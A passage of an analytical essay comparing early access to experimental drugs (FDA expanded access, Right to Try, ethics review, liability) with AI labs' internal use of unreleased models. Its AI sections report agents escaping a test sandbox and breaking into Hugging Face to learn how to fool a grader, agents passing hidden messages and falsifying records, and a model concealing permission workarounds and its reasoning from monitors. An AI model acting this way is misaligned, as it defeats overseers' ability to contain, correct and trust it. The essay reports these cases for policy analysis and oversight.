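- **Protection of trials.** Supplying the drug will not interfere with the studies that could support its approval.

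The FDA decides whether a request meets these conditions. For a single patient, the doctor must also determine that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease, and the FDA must find that the patient cannot get it through another study or program, according to FindLaw. The FDA requires more evidence when more people will receive the drug. Borysowski and Górski cite a case in which the FDA allowed one patient to receive a drug based only on laboratory and animal data, whereas programs for hundreds or thousands of patients have mostly begun after Phase 3. This is sensible because a mistake in a large program hurts more people, but it also means that a patient whose doctor can prepare an individual application may get a drug years before everyone else.

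#### The developer's consent

Patients get early access only if the developer agrees. *Expanded Access to IMPs*, citing the FDA's draft guidance, reports that the agency "cannot compel a sponsor to provide expanded access". According to Raus, a developer can refuse without giving a reason, or agree and distribute the drug as it sees fit. Some companies hold lotteries and others decide case by case. When Roche opened a program for the AIDS drug ddC in 1990, it accepted only patients for whom both AZT and ddI had failed. ACT UP called this too restrictive, Pink Sheet reported, but Roche was entitled to set those terms.

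#### Ethics review and consent

The patient's doctor is responsible for getting an ethics committee's approval. Since 2017 the committee's chair or another designated member has been able to review a request for one patient without a full meeting. In an emergency the doctor can treat first and notify the committee within five working days, according to Clinical Leader (2025). An emergency means that treatment has to begin within hours. AGG's *Let It Grow* notes that informed consent is still required.

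The US, Spain and Italy require an ethics committee to approve expanded access, while Canada, Britain, France and Germany do not, according to Borysowski, Ehni and Górski (2017), in *Ethics review in compassionate use*. The main argument against requiring approval is that these committees exist to protect research subjects, and expanded access is treatment. Borysowski and colleagues reply that large programs often collect research data, that the drugs are unproven, and that desperate patients tend to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks. Somebody independent should therefore check the consent form, the doctor's qualifications and how patients are selected.

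Their argument is convincing about consent but weaker about selection. A committee considering one request sees a patient who already has a determined doctor and usually a willing company. It can judge whether treatment is reasonable for that person, but it doesn't see the people who never applied or whom the company refused.

#### Reports and charges

The FDA says developers must send it safety reports, plus an annual report if access continues for a year or more. They must report a suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days, or within seven if it is fatal or life-threatening. No law requires anyone to publish the results, although the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code, has asked doctors to do so. *Current State of Compassionate Phage Therapy* (McCallin, Sacher and colleagues, 2019) quotes a version that lets a doctor try an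 unproven treatment when proven ones have failed, but calls for research on it afterwards and for new information to be made public "where appropriate".

Developers that charge a single patient can recover only direct costs, such as materials, labour and shipping. This rule stops companies from auctioning scarce doses, but hospital care and extra tests can still be expensive, and insurers may not pay for them. Edwards and colleagues note that France covers the cost of drugs in its early access program while Britain does not, and that this difference affects which products companies offer in each country.

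The limit on charging patients above cost also does not stop a rich patient from gaining influence in other ways. Sid Sijbrandij did not need to pay above cost for Shasqi's drug, because he had already invested in the company.

### Publicity and an outside committee

In March 2014 Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old cancer survivor in Memphis, had a life-threatening viral infection after a bone marrow transplant. His doctors wanted brincidofovir, an antiviral from a small company called Chimerix. Chimerix, which had ended its compassionate use program to concentrate its money and staff on trials, refused. Its chief executive argued that if he gave the drug to Josh, he would have to give it to others in the same position. Josh's family started a social media campaign, and within days the company agreed with the FDA to open a 20-patient trial with Josh as its first participant. He recovered from the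 infection.

This was better than a private favour because other patients could join the trial and researchers could record what happened to all of them. But the company changed its mind because of public pressure, and the children who benefited needed the drug no more than those the company had refused before the campaign. Raus notes that several petitions for individual patients have gathered more than 100,000 signatures. Such support depends on a sympathetic story and on relatives with the time and skill to tell it.

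The drug company Janssen tried to keep such pressure from influencing its decisions. In 2015 it asked the medical ethics department at New York University, where Arthur Caplan worked, to set up a Compassionate Use Advisory Committee of doctors, ethicists and patient representatives. The pilot covered daratumumab, a drug for multiple myeloma, the cancer that had killed Frederick Baron seven years earlier. Janssen's doctors screened the requests, and the committee reviewed them without seeing patients' names. According to Borysowski and Górski, the committee's criteria were based on giving priority to patients whom the drug was unlikely to harm and who had the best medical chance of benefiting, and on ignoring social characteristics unless they affected that chance, as age might.

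If the committee had existed in 2008 and Baron had applied to it for a drug, calls from a former president would have had little influence, because its members would not have known whose request they were reading. They also did not work for the company, so they had less reason to please its investors or protect its reputation. Anonymous requests and outside reviewers are both improvements on how Biogen and Regeneron handled their famous patients.

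However, the committee only advised Janssen, which made the final decision. The committee could also consider only the requests that reached it. Citing the committee's account, Borysowski and Górski report that in at least some programs most requests come from a very small number of doctors. An impartial committee doesn't help patients whose doctors have never heard of the drug. Borysowski and Górski suggest training doctors and publishing more information about programs, which would probably help more patients than refining the criteria further.

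Medical criteria also require a value judgment. Giving priority to those most likely to benefit can mean turning away the sickest, whom the Toronto doctors had tried to treat first. Either rule is defensible, and a company that announces one in advance at least can't freely switch to the other to favor an important patient.

### The WHO's conditions for emergencies

In August 2014, days after the two American missionaries received ZMapp, the World Health Organization convened a panel on whether doctors could ethically use untested treatments for Ebola. The panel agreed that they could, under certain conditions. WHO's 2016 guidance on ethics in outbreaks set out these conditions in a framework called monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions. It applies when no proven treatment exists and researchers cannot start a trial immediately. The treatment must have support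 from at least laboratory or animal studies, and an expert committee must judge that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The country's authorities and an ethics committee must approve its use. Doctors must have the means to manage side effects, and they must obtain the patient's consent, monitor the results and share them promptly.

The last of these conditions makes the framework stricter than ordinary expanded access, which does not require publication. The framework also treats emergency use as a bridge to a trial, so that use should end or change when a trial becomes possible. That approach would have suited West Africa, where the ZMapp trial started too late to enroll enough patients.

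It would have been of limited help to Khan. His doctors would have had an agreed procedure and an ethics committee to share the responsibility. But the consent requirement only stops doctors from treating a patient against his will. It doesn't oblige them to offer a treatment, so they could still have withheld the drug without telling him. WHO also cannot make a manufacturer supply a drug or a government share its doses.

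### The right to try

Supporters of looser access think the FDA and ethics committees have too much control. They argue that dying patients should be free to accept a risk if they understand it, and that even a short delay may deprive them of their only chance. Raus reports that by 2016, 24 US states had passed or were passing "right to try" laws. In 2018, Congress passed the federal law, which Trump championed but did not use when he caught COVID-19.

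The Right to Try Act covers patients who have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial. The two routes differ mainly in who reviews the decision:

| | Expanded access | Right to Try Act |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest stage of testing | Any, if the evidence justifies the risk | After Phase 1 |
| Patient's informed consent | Required | Required, in writing |
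| Developer's consent | Required | Required |
| FDA permission | Required | Not required |
| Ethics committee | Required | Not required |
| Serious, unexpected reactions | Report within 7 or 15 days | Report in an annual summary |

The act also addresses Biogen's fear about Baron. The FDA generally cannot use a bad outcome under the act to delay or block a drug's approval, unless the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety. The act protects companies and doctors from most lawsuits too. These provisions give developers a better reason to grant requests than expanded access does.

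The argument against the act is that the FDA rarely blocked access. GAO found that the agency had allowed 99% of the expanded access requests it received from 2012 to 2015, and the FDA can approve an emergency request by telephone. The 99% figure somewhat overstates how easily patients got access, because a doctor usually has no reason to apply to the FDA once the company has refused. The act's main weakness is that it doesn't address these refusals. It removes the need for FDA permission, but companies can still refuse, and few have used the act.

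The FDA's review also does some good when the agency approves a request. Its commissioner told Congress in 2017 that the agency recommended changes in about one case in ten, such as to the dose or the safety monitoring. Reviewers see unpublished data, so they may know about side effects that the patient's doctor doesn't. Borysowski and Górski conclude that experimental treatment without a regulator's review is generally inadvisable.

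Passing a Phase 1 trial provides little reassurance about a drug. An analysis of 1,442 drugs, cited by Borysowski and colleagues, implies that about 20% of those that pass Phase 1 eventually win approval.

Looser rules can also weaken limits on price. The act still limits charges to direct costs, but no FDA official has to approve the charge beforehand. Edwards and colleagues describe how BrainStorm Cell Therapeutics considered using the act to sell its experimental treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, at a "semi-commercial" price well above its direct costs. The company later dropped the plan.

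Several states have since gone further. Between 2023 and 2025, Nevada and other states followed Arizona in expanding their right-to-try laws to cover treatments designed for one patient's genes, which can hardly go through a conventional trial because nobody else could take them. Sijbrandij's personalised vaccine shows why this might be useful. In 2023, Montana opened drugs that had passed Phase 1 to people who were not seriously ill, and in 2025 it created licences for clinics that sell them. This is harder to defend, because someone with years to live has more to lose from an unsafe drug and more time to wait for better evidence. The clinics must spend 2% of their profits on helping Montana residents get access, which suggests that legislators expected most customers to be people who can pay.

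### The freedom to refuse or favour

Formal rules have worked best when they depend on facts an outsider can check. The FDA can ask whether a patient has other options, whether a trial is still enrolling and how much a dose cost to make. Expanded access patients today are also far more likely to know that the drug is unproven than Ellen Roche was when she inhaled hexamethonium. Much of the remaining danger comes from people who avoid the rules, as William Halford did.

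Favouritism has been harder to remove. Borysowski and Górski compared the rules in the US, the European Union, Canada and Australia and found that none addresses fairness in choosing patients. US companies' policies are now public, and the non-profit Reagan-Udall Foundation runs an online guide to them, so doctors can more easily find out whom to ask. But a company that promises to consider each request individually is still as free as before to choose which patients get the drug.

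Regulators could force companies to supply their drugs, but this might use up the small stocks that trials need and could bankrupt a start-up with one product. Raus proposes the more modest requirement that companies choosing to offer early access distribute it through a well-designed and fair process. A company might respond by refusing everyone, which would treat patients equally but help none of them. Regulators could discourage this by making every developer report how many requests it received, how many it granted and on what grounds. These reports would reveal both blanket refusals and exceptions for people such as a company's largest investor.

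## Who uses unreleased AI systems, and what has gone wrong?

AI labs are similarly free to choose who uses their unreleased systems. Their own staff get access first. By late 2026, labs had also given access to selected companies, outside testers and government bodies, usually for narrower purposes.

Staff use these systems largely to build and test AI. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI researchers used Codex, the company's programming system, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases.

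Outside testers get less access. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' written reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR used. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil version of its model Claude and looking for ways to run without permission. Labs have given METR access and computing credit for its research, so METR depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses.

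*Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from mid-2026, is mainly about access to AI systems for working with them rather than testing them. It reports that in late June the most powerful internal models were not for sale, and that almost none of the outside safety organisations it lists could use them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic described the model at length without releasing it to the public. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic wanted some assurance that it would not damage the company's computer systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed a 24-hour stress test and that staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so its staff had a six-week head start on everyone else.

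Anthropic reported that the model had made its staff four times as productive on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what this means. Read literally, the claim would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours' work in one. When Anthropic asked 16 people about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, their estimates of the gain ranged from 30% to 700%. A range that wide suggests that people were guessing or measuring different things. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff surveys, noting that people find such questions hard to answer accurately and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

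Even a real fourfold gain in staff productivity would not make research four times faster. Suppose staff work takes two-thirds of a project's time and waiting for computers to run experiments takes the rest. If the staff work goes four times faster, the project takes half as long. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is whether a model compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview did not, but it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model.

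Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic judged that general release could help attackers as well as defenders, so it instead set up Project Glasswing, which gives the model to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. It also let outside groups, including government bodies, test the model for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons development and loss of human control.

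The case for Glasswing resembles the case for vaccinating nurses first, since a company that repairs a widely used browser protects everyone who uses it. That is a better reason for early access than friendship or money. However, Anthropic picked the partners itself, and its safety policy did not require it to restrict the model, so it could have set different limits on who got access.

On 28 May, three months after staff had started using Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of a new public model, Claude Opus 4.8, and concluded that it did not go beyond what Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic later offered a more capable model in two versions. The restricted version, Mythos 5, kept its cybersecurity skills. The other, Fable 5, detects cybersecurity requests and passes them to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such work. Fable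 5 users therefore had a newer model without the cybersecurity ability that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

### How far ahead are internal systems?

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

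Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many standard tests. The index estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is, so it can place models on one scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) compares it to the total score in China's university entrance exam. According to the same article, METR listed an internal system called Model 4, which finished training in September or October and scored 178.6. The public model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 174.5, and Claude Mythos 5.1 172.5.

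Model 4's 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 is equal to about seven weeks of progress at the faster of two rates Anthropic estimated in the spring, and about three months at the slower. Anthropic estimated that its models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and 28.8 points a year afterwards. *Model access for third-parties* guessed that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months, so the measured gap is at or below the bottom of that range. The gap may have changed, because Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* presents a newer model than the 5.1 version in that comparison.

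The seven-week delay understates the advantage of working inside a lab. Staff can also run a model without some of the public safeguards and with far more computing power. And as progress speeds up, the same delay leaves outsiders further behind. *Model access for third-parties* gives a forecast in which AI makes software research 2.8 times faster for insiders in June 2028, and perhaps 1.5 times faster for people whose models are six months old. By February 2029 the figures are 84 and 3.3. The forecast is very speculative and, according to the essay, probably exaggerates the gap for outsiders, who mostly do other kinds of work.

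Estimates of the pace of AI progress also depend on whether internal models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that internal models rule out an argument one could make from public models alone, that Mythos was a single jump and progress was otherwise no faster than before. With internal models included, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

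Both the gap and the acceleration are uncertain. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so outsiders have to take much of the data on trust.

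Anthropic could also remove non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial and safety reason, but the removal leaves readers unable to check the strongest part of the argument.

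METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the evidence meant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A public estimate based on released models would probably have missed this possibility.

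In autumn 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the system that found it, so these results are better evidence of what internal systems can do than any company's test scores. They are much weaker evidence of how reliable the systems are, because labs choose which successes to publish, much as scientists who experimented on themselves did.

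### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected and contained an intrusion into part of its systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI system and described using the company's own AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

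Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with the safeguards against such work turned off. It had meant to isolate the test from the internet, but some of the agents (copies of a model, each working on a task) got past the controls. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat.

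About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. A rule that covered only unreleased systems would have missed part of the incident.

#### Missed warnings

OpenAI acknowledged in an August technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In May, agents in training had started leaving messages for one another in an internal software store. An internal team noticed some of these messages, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

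A week later the agents' activity knocked the software store offline, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Agents got onto the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

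The OpenAI incident seems to resemble the Johns Hopkins study that killed Ellen Roche, in which the lead researcher attributed the first warning sign to a cold. OpenAI staff identified the test as the source of the alert and let the test continue. In both cases, people saw the warning but treated an explanation of its source as a reason to continue.

#### Disclosure

OpenAI disclosed its models' link to the attack only a day after finding it, but its first account left a lot out. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called for far more detail so that others could learn from the case, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement the same week, according to Fortune (2026).

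Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He asked for the details of the attack to be made public and for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives selected defenders access to its models for cybersecurity work. Helping a victim recover makes sense, but the access would have been more useful to Hugging Face before the attack. The programmer Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Glasswing has the same weakness, since a lab has to guess which organisations will need help.

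#### The outside inquiry

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company over three visits, spoke with nine researchers and worked from about 1,300 records of what agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

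Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic grader worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's July account, which described an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. Between 30 and 40% of the test's target programs could not be attacked in the way the instructions required, and agents given an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

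OpenAI limited the inquiry to dates it chose, which left out the first warnings in May, and could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they reported no important removals beyond those they had marked. They agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach had gone, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the planned fixes were adequate. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credit.

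The incident also limited the investigation. The investigators could not run the prototype because OpenAI had shut it down, even for its own researchers. They had too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the models involved. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications appeared to be small experiments, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot.

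According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a thorough inquiry would need, among other things, to run every model involved, interview staff, read complete records and search the training data for similar incidents. The investigators got interviews and most of the records, but could not run the main model or study its training. They could explain what the agents did much better than why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

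#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first shut down and encrypted the prototype and tightened controls on its research systems, even though this slowed research. In its August plan, it also promised stronger barriers around research systems, regular automated security tests, monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training and a centralised process for responding to incidents.

OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It had a reason to remove the models' refusals, since it was testing what they could do, but not to go without monitoring. It could have let the models attempt every task while another system monitored for activity outside the test.

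The changes may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

#### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic had disclosed smaller problems in April. Staff had found Mythos Preview so reliable that they often gave it more permissions than they gave earlier models and checked on it less. On rare occasions it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and early versions sometimes appeared to hide what they had done. Anthropic's examples include the model covering up a way around its permissions and covering up its access to a test's correct answer.

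Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far by almost every measure, but a better-behaved model can still cause more harm. If a model fails half as often but staff let it do four times as much unsupervised work, unsupervised failures will double. A more capable model can also do more damage each time it fails. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had found problems in its own safety processes only after staff had begun using the model.

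### Employees' doubts

In late November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They may have had good reason to hide their names from their employers, but readers cannot tell how senior they were, how many had seen the models themselves or how many colleagues disagreed. Two dozen people could all be right about a serious danger and still be a small minority of the staff, so the phrase "many employees" is weaker evidence about opinion inside the labs than it sounds.

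Other evidence supports some of what they described. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making AI systems behave as intended, had written publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. The July incident had also shown that an internal model could get past a lab's controls.

The sources' most worrying claim is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. If so, the part of OpenAI's plan that depends on reading that reasoning would be less useful. The July agents were easier to catch in this respect. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

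Neither company rejected the concerns outright in its reply to Axios. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the labs and sell outsiders only products built with them. A fair objection is that Hugging Face was attacked by a prototype that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Keeping a dangerous model private stops criminals from renting it, but staff would still use it, and their early access would become permanent.

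## Does the comparison hold when outsiders bear the risk?

The largest difference between the two fields is that a patient, who bears most of the physical risk of an untested drug, can refuse it, while Hugging Face could not refuse OpenAI's prototype because it did not know about the test. Early access to a drug can also harm other people, but mostly by using up scarce doses or slowing a trial. A lab's internal use can directly harm people who never agreed to it and may never learn the cause.

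### Cars, planes and pathogens

In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, contrasts two kinds of testing. A car manufacturer can drive a prototype around its own campus without endangering pedestrians elsewhere, however defective the car is. A laboratory that tests new pathogens has to control conditions such as air pressure, or a pathogen may get out. Adler thinks AI is more like the pathogen, because a system that helps write the security code confining it might weaken that code and escape.

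A reader objected that test planes would be a better comparison, because engineers can test the parts on the ground but eventually have to fly the whole aircraft, which may damage its surroundings. Adler replied that he also wanted to convey that a breach of containment might be irreparable. That is a good reason to prefer his comparison, since a pathogen keeps multiplying and an AI system with access to outside computers might copy itself, whereas a crash is over once the plane has hit the ground.

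So far the evidence supports only part of his comparison. OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company, but OpenAI could still shut them down. Much internal use is also unlike pathogen research because it puts nobody outside the company at risk, as when an employee asks a model to shorten a memo. The analogy fits best when a system has wide permissions and little supervision.

Stix and colleagues also reviewed drugs and medical devices before settling on pathogens, chemicals and pesticides as the closest matches for AI. Besides accidents that spread, they wanted cases in which regulators already oversee a product before it goes on sale. Drugs easily meet that condition. Presumably they fell short on spread, because a bad reaction to a pill stays in the person who swallowed it. (William Halford's herpes vaccine is a partial exception, since a live virus can in principle pass to somebody else.)

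In the United States, an organisation must register with the health department before it may possess certain dangerous pathogens. It has to submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the Attorney General assesses the security risk. A company researching a new chemical has to assess the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with it, including its staff. Before a limited market test, it must also tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum number of people it will expose. Pesticide makers need a permit to test outside the normal registration system, and the agency considers earlier results on toxicity and environmental damage before granting one.

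These rules substitute for consent. Before the work starts, a government agency decides on behalf of a city's residents, without asking them, whether a laboratory there may keep the Ebola virus. This suggests that an AI rule modelled on patient consent would protect a lab's staff but nobody else.

### A lab that bears 2% of the harm

Suppose using a system internally is worth 100 to a lab and carries a 1% chance of an accident that does 50,000 in harm. The lab would bear 2% of that harm through repairs, legal costs and lost business, and outsiders would bear the rest. The expected harm to the lab is 0.01 × 0.02 × 50,000 = 10. The expected harm to everyone, including the lab, is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500. The lab goes ahead because 100 is more than 10, although the total expected harm is five times the benefit.

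A patient with the same odds would decide differently. If the patient bore 90% of the harm, their expected harm would be 450, so taking the drug for a benefit of 100 would make no sense.

The lab has not made a mistake in its arithmetic, so a more accurate risk assessment would not change its decision. Now suppose that it could buy a safeguard for 30 that cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.1%:

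| Choice | Balance for the lab | Balance for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system without the safeguard | 100 − 10 = 90 | 100 − 500 = −400 |
| Use it with the safeguard | 100 − 30 − 1 = 69 | 100 − 30 − 50 = 20 |
| Do not use it | 0 | 0 |

Using the system with the safeguard is best overall, but the lab does better by skipping the safeguard. It would buy the safeguard if it bore about 7% of the harm. If no safeguard existed, it would have to bear more than 20% before it gave up the system. A rule that makes the lab bear only part of the harm can therefore improve its decision.

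These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the same problem arises whenever a lab gets a much larger share of the benefit than of the harm. The problem is smaller if outsiders benefit too, for example because internal research leads to new medicines or finds security flaws before criminals do.

### Labs' own reasons to be careful

Labs can reply that they have strong reasons to avoid a disaster. A system that sabotages code would probably damage its own lab first. A serious accident would drive away customers and invite regulation, and the people who run labs would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites studies which found that the reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they might lose. OpenAI tightened its controls after the July attack, even though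 this slowed its research.

A lab does have something to lose, but the reply works only if that loss is enough to change the lab's choice. The lab in the example also has a reason to be careful, worth 10, and still makes the wrong choice. Fear for one's own life is a stronger reason, but an executive who expects a rival to take the same risk next month may think that holding back would add little safety. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this pressure weakens security. Isolating a powerful model from the internet and vetting the people who can reach it takes money and time, while the first company to automate its research gains an advantage that compounds.

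Reputation also protects outsiders only if somebody finds out what happened. Biogen refused to give Frederick Baron its drug partly because it feared new restrictions if he did badly, which is good evidence that self-interest can make a company cautious. But Biogen feared a regulator that would learn of the outcome and could act on it. A lab has less to fear if its internal system corrupts a later model's training data undetected.

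### Other differences from medicine

A drug treats the person who takes it, whereas an internal AI system gives a company an advantage over others. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which a lab that automates its own researchers builds better models and moves further ahead. They worry that such a lab could gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing, in the worst case enough for a coup. That is speculative, but even a smaller advantage affects the calculation above. Ramakrishnan notes that labs might use internal models to trade on financial markets, and that the public record does not show whether they already do. Much of a trader's profit can come from other traders. If 80 of the lab's gain of 100 came from other traders' losses, using the system would be worth only 20 to society.

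A drug's formula stays the same throughout its trials, so the Phase 3 results apply to the compound that patients later buy. By contrast, Kwon and Casper point out that a lab can keep retraining an internal AI system on company data and connecting it to new tools. It can also split one system into several versions that develop separately. Public products change too, but customers want stable versions, which gives a lab natural points to test again. An internal system may go from experiment to daily necessity without anyone deciding to deploy it.

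Small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment. Suppose a lab tests a system in January and promises to test it again after any change that raises its risk by at least 5%. If the lab then makes 30 changes that each raise the risk by 2%, the risk rises by 81% in total, but the lab never has to repeat the test. Such changes also weaken the evidence from months of safe use, because much of that use was of an earlier system.

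Medicine had a version of this problem in 1955, when some batches of polio vaccine were faulty. But a drug company that changes its product has departed from what it tested, whereas AI labs change their internal systems routinely.

When Anne Miller received half of the penicillin in the United States, nobody else could have that half. An employee who uses an unreleased AI system doesn't use it up, because software can run in many places at once. Access is still limited by the lab's policy and by its computing power, which it has to divide between its own research and its customers. Complaints that insiders took somebody else's dose therefore carry less weight in AI. But copying also increases the danger, because someone who steals a model has the whole system, while a stolen vial holds only a few doses. A lab can also run a faulty system as hundreds of agents in the same week, whereas a Phase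 1 trial exposes a few dozen people and raises the dose in steps.

Early access to a drug comes before an approval decision, so a patient who waits will eventually learn what the trials found and whether the FDA approved the drug. A lab considering internal use of an AI model has no comparable decision to wait for. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines the word. The developer also makes the decision itself, so waiting is useful only if it does something with the time.

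### Compensation and liability

Patients injured through early access to experimental medicine do not always receive compensation. US rules do not require researchers to pay injured volunteers. For studies with more than minimal risk, the consent form only has to explain whether compensation or treatment is available. The Right to Try Act also shields companies and doctors from most lawsuits. One defence of these rules, though a harsh one, is that the patient knew the risk and accepted it. A lab whose AI system harms an outsider cannot use this defence, so outsiders have a stronger claim to compensation than patients do.

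In the United States, an accident victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* instead proposes strict liability, the rule for ultrahazardous activities, under which a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Strict liability would make the lab in the example count the whole expected harm of 500 and buy the safeguard. Negligence could have the same effect, since a jury might well find it careless to skip a precaution that costs 30 and prevents 450 in expected harm.

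The choice matters more when no safeguard exists. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that a negligence claim then fails because the court has no missing precaution to point to. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead at all can be negligent. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that drug companies breach their duty of care if they sell a drug knowing that it is too harmful for anyone to use. The same reasoning could cover a decision to run a dangerous AI system internally.

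Ramakrishnan prefers negligence largely because strict liability doesn't account for benefits to other people. Suppose there were no safeguard, and the lab's work would bring 100 in benefits to the lab and 450 to outsiders. The total benefit of 550 would exceed the expected harm of 500, but a lab that had to pay for all the harm would stop. This is a serious objection to strict liability for public models, which help millions of users in ways that the developer can't charge for. The objection is weaker for internal use, because the lab keeps more of the benefit.

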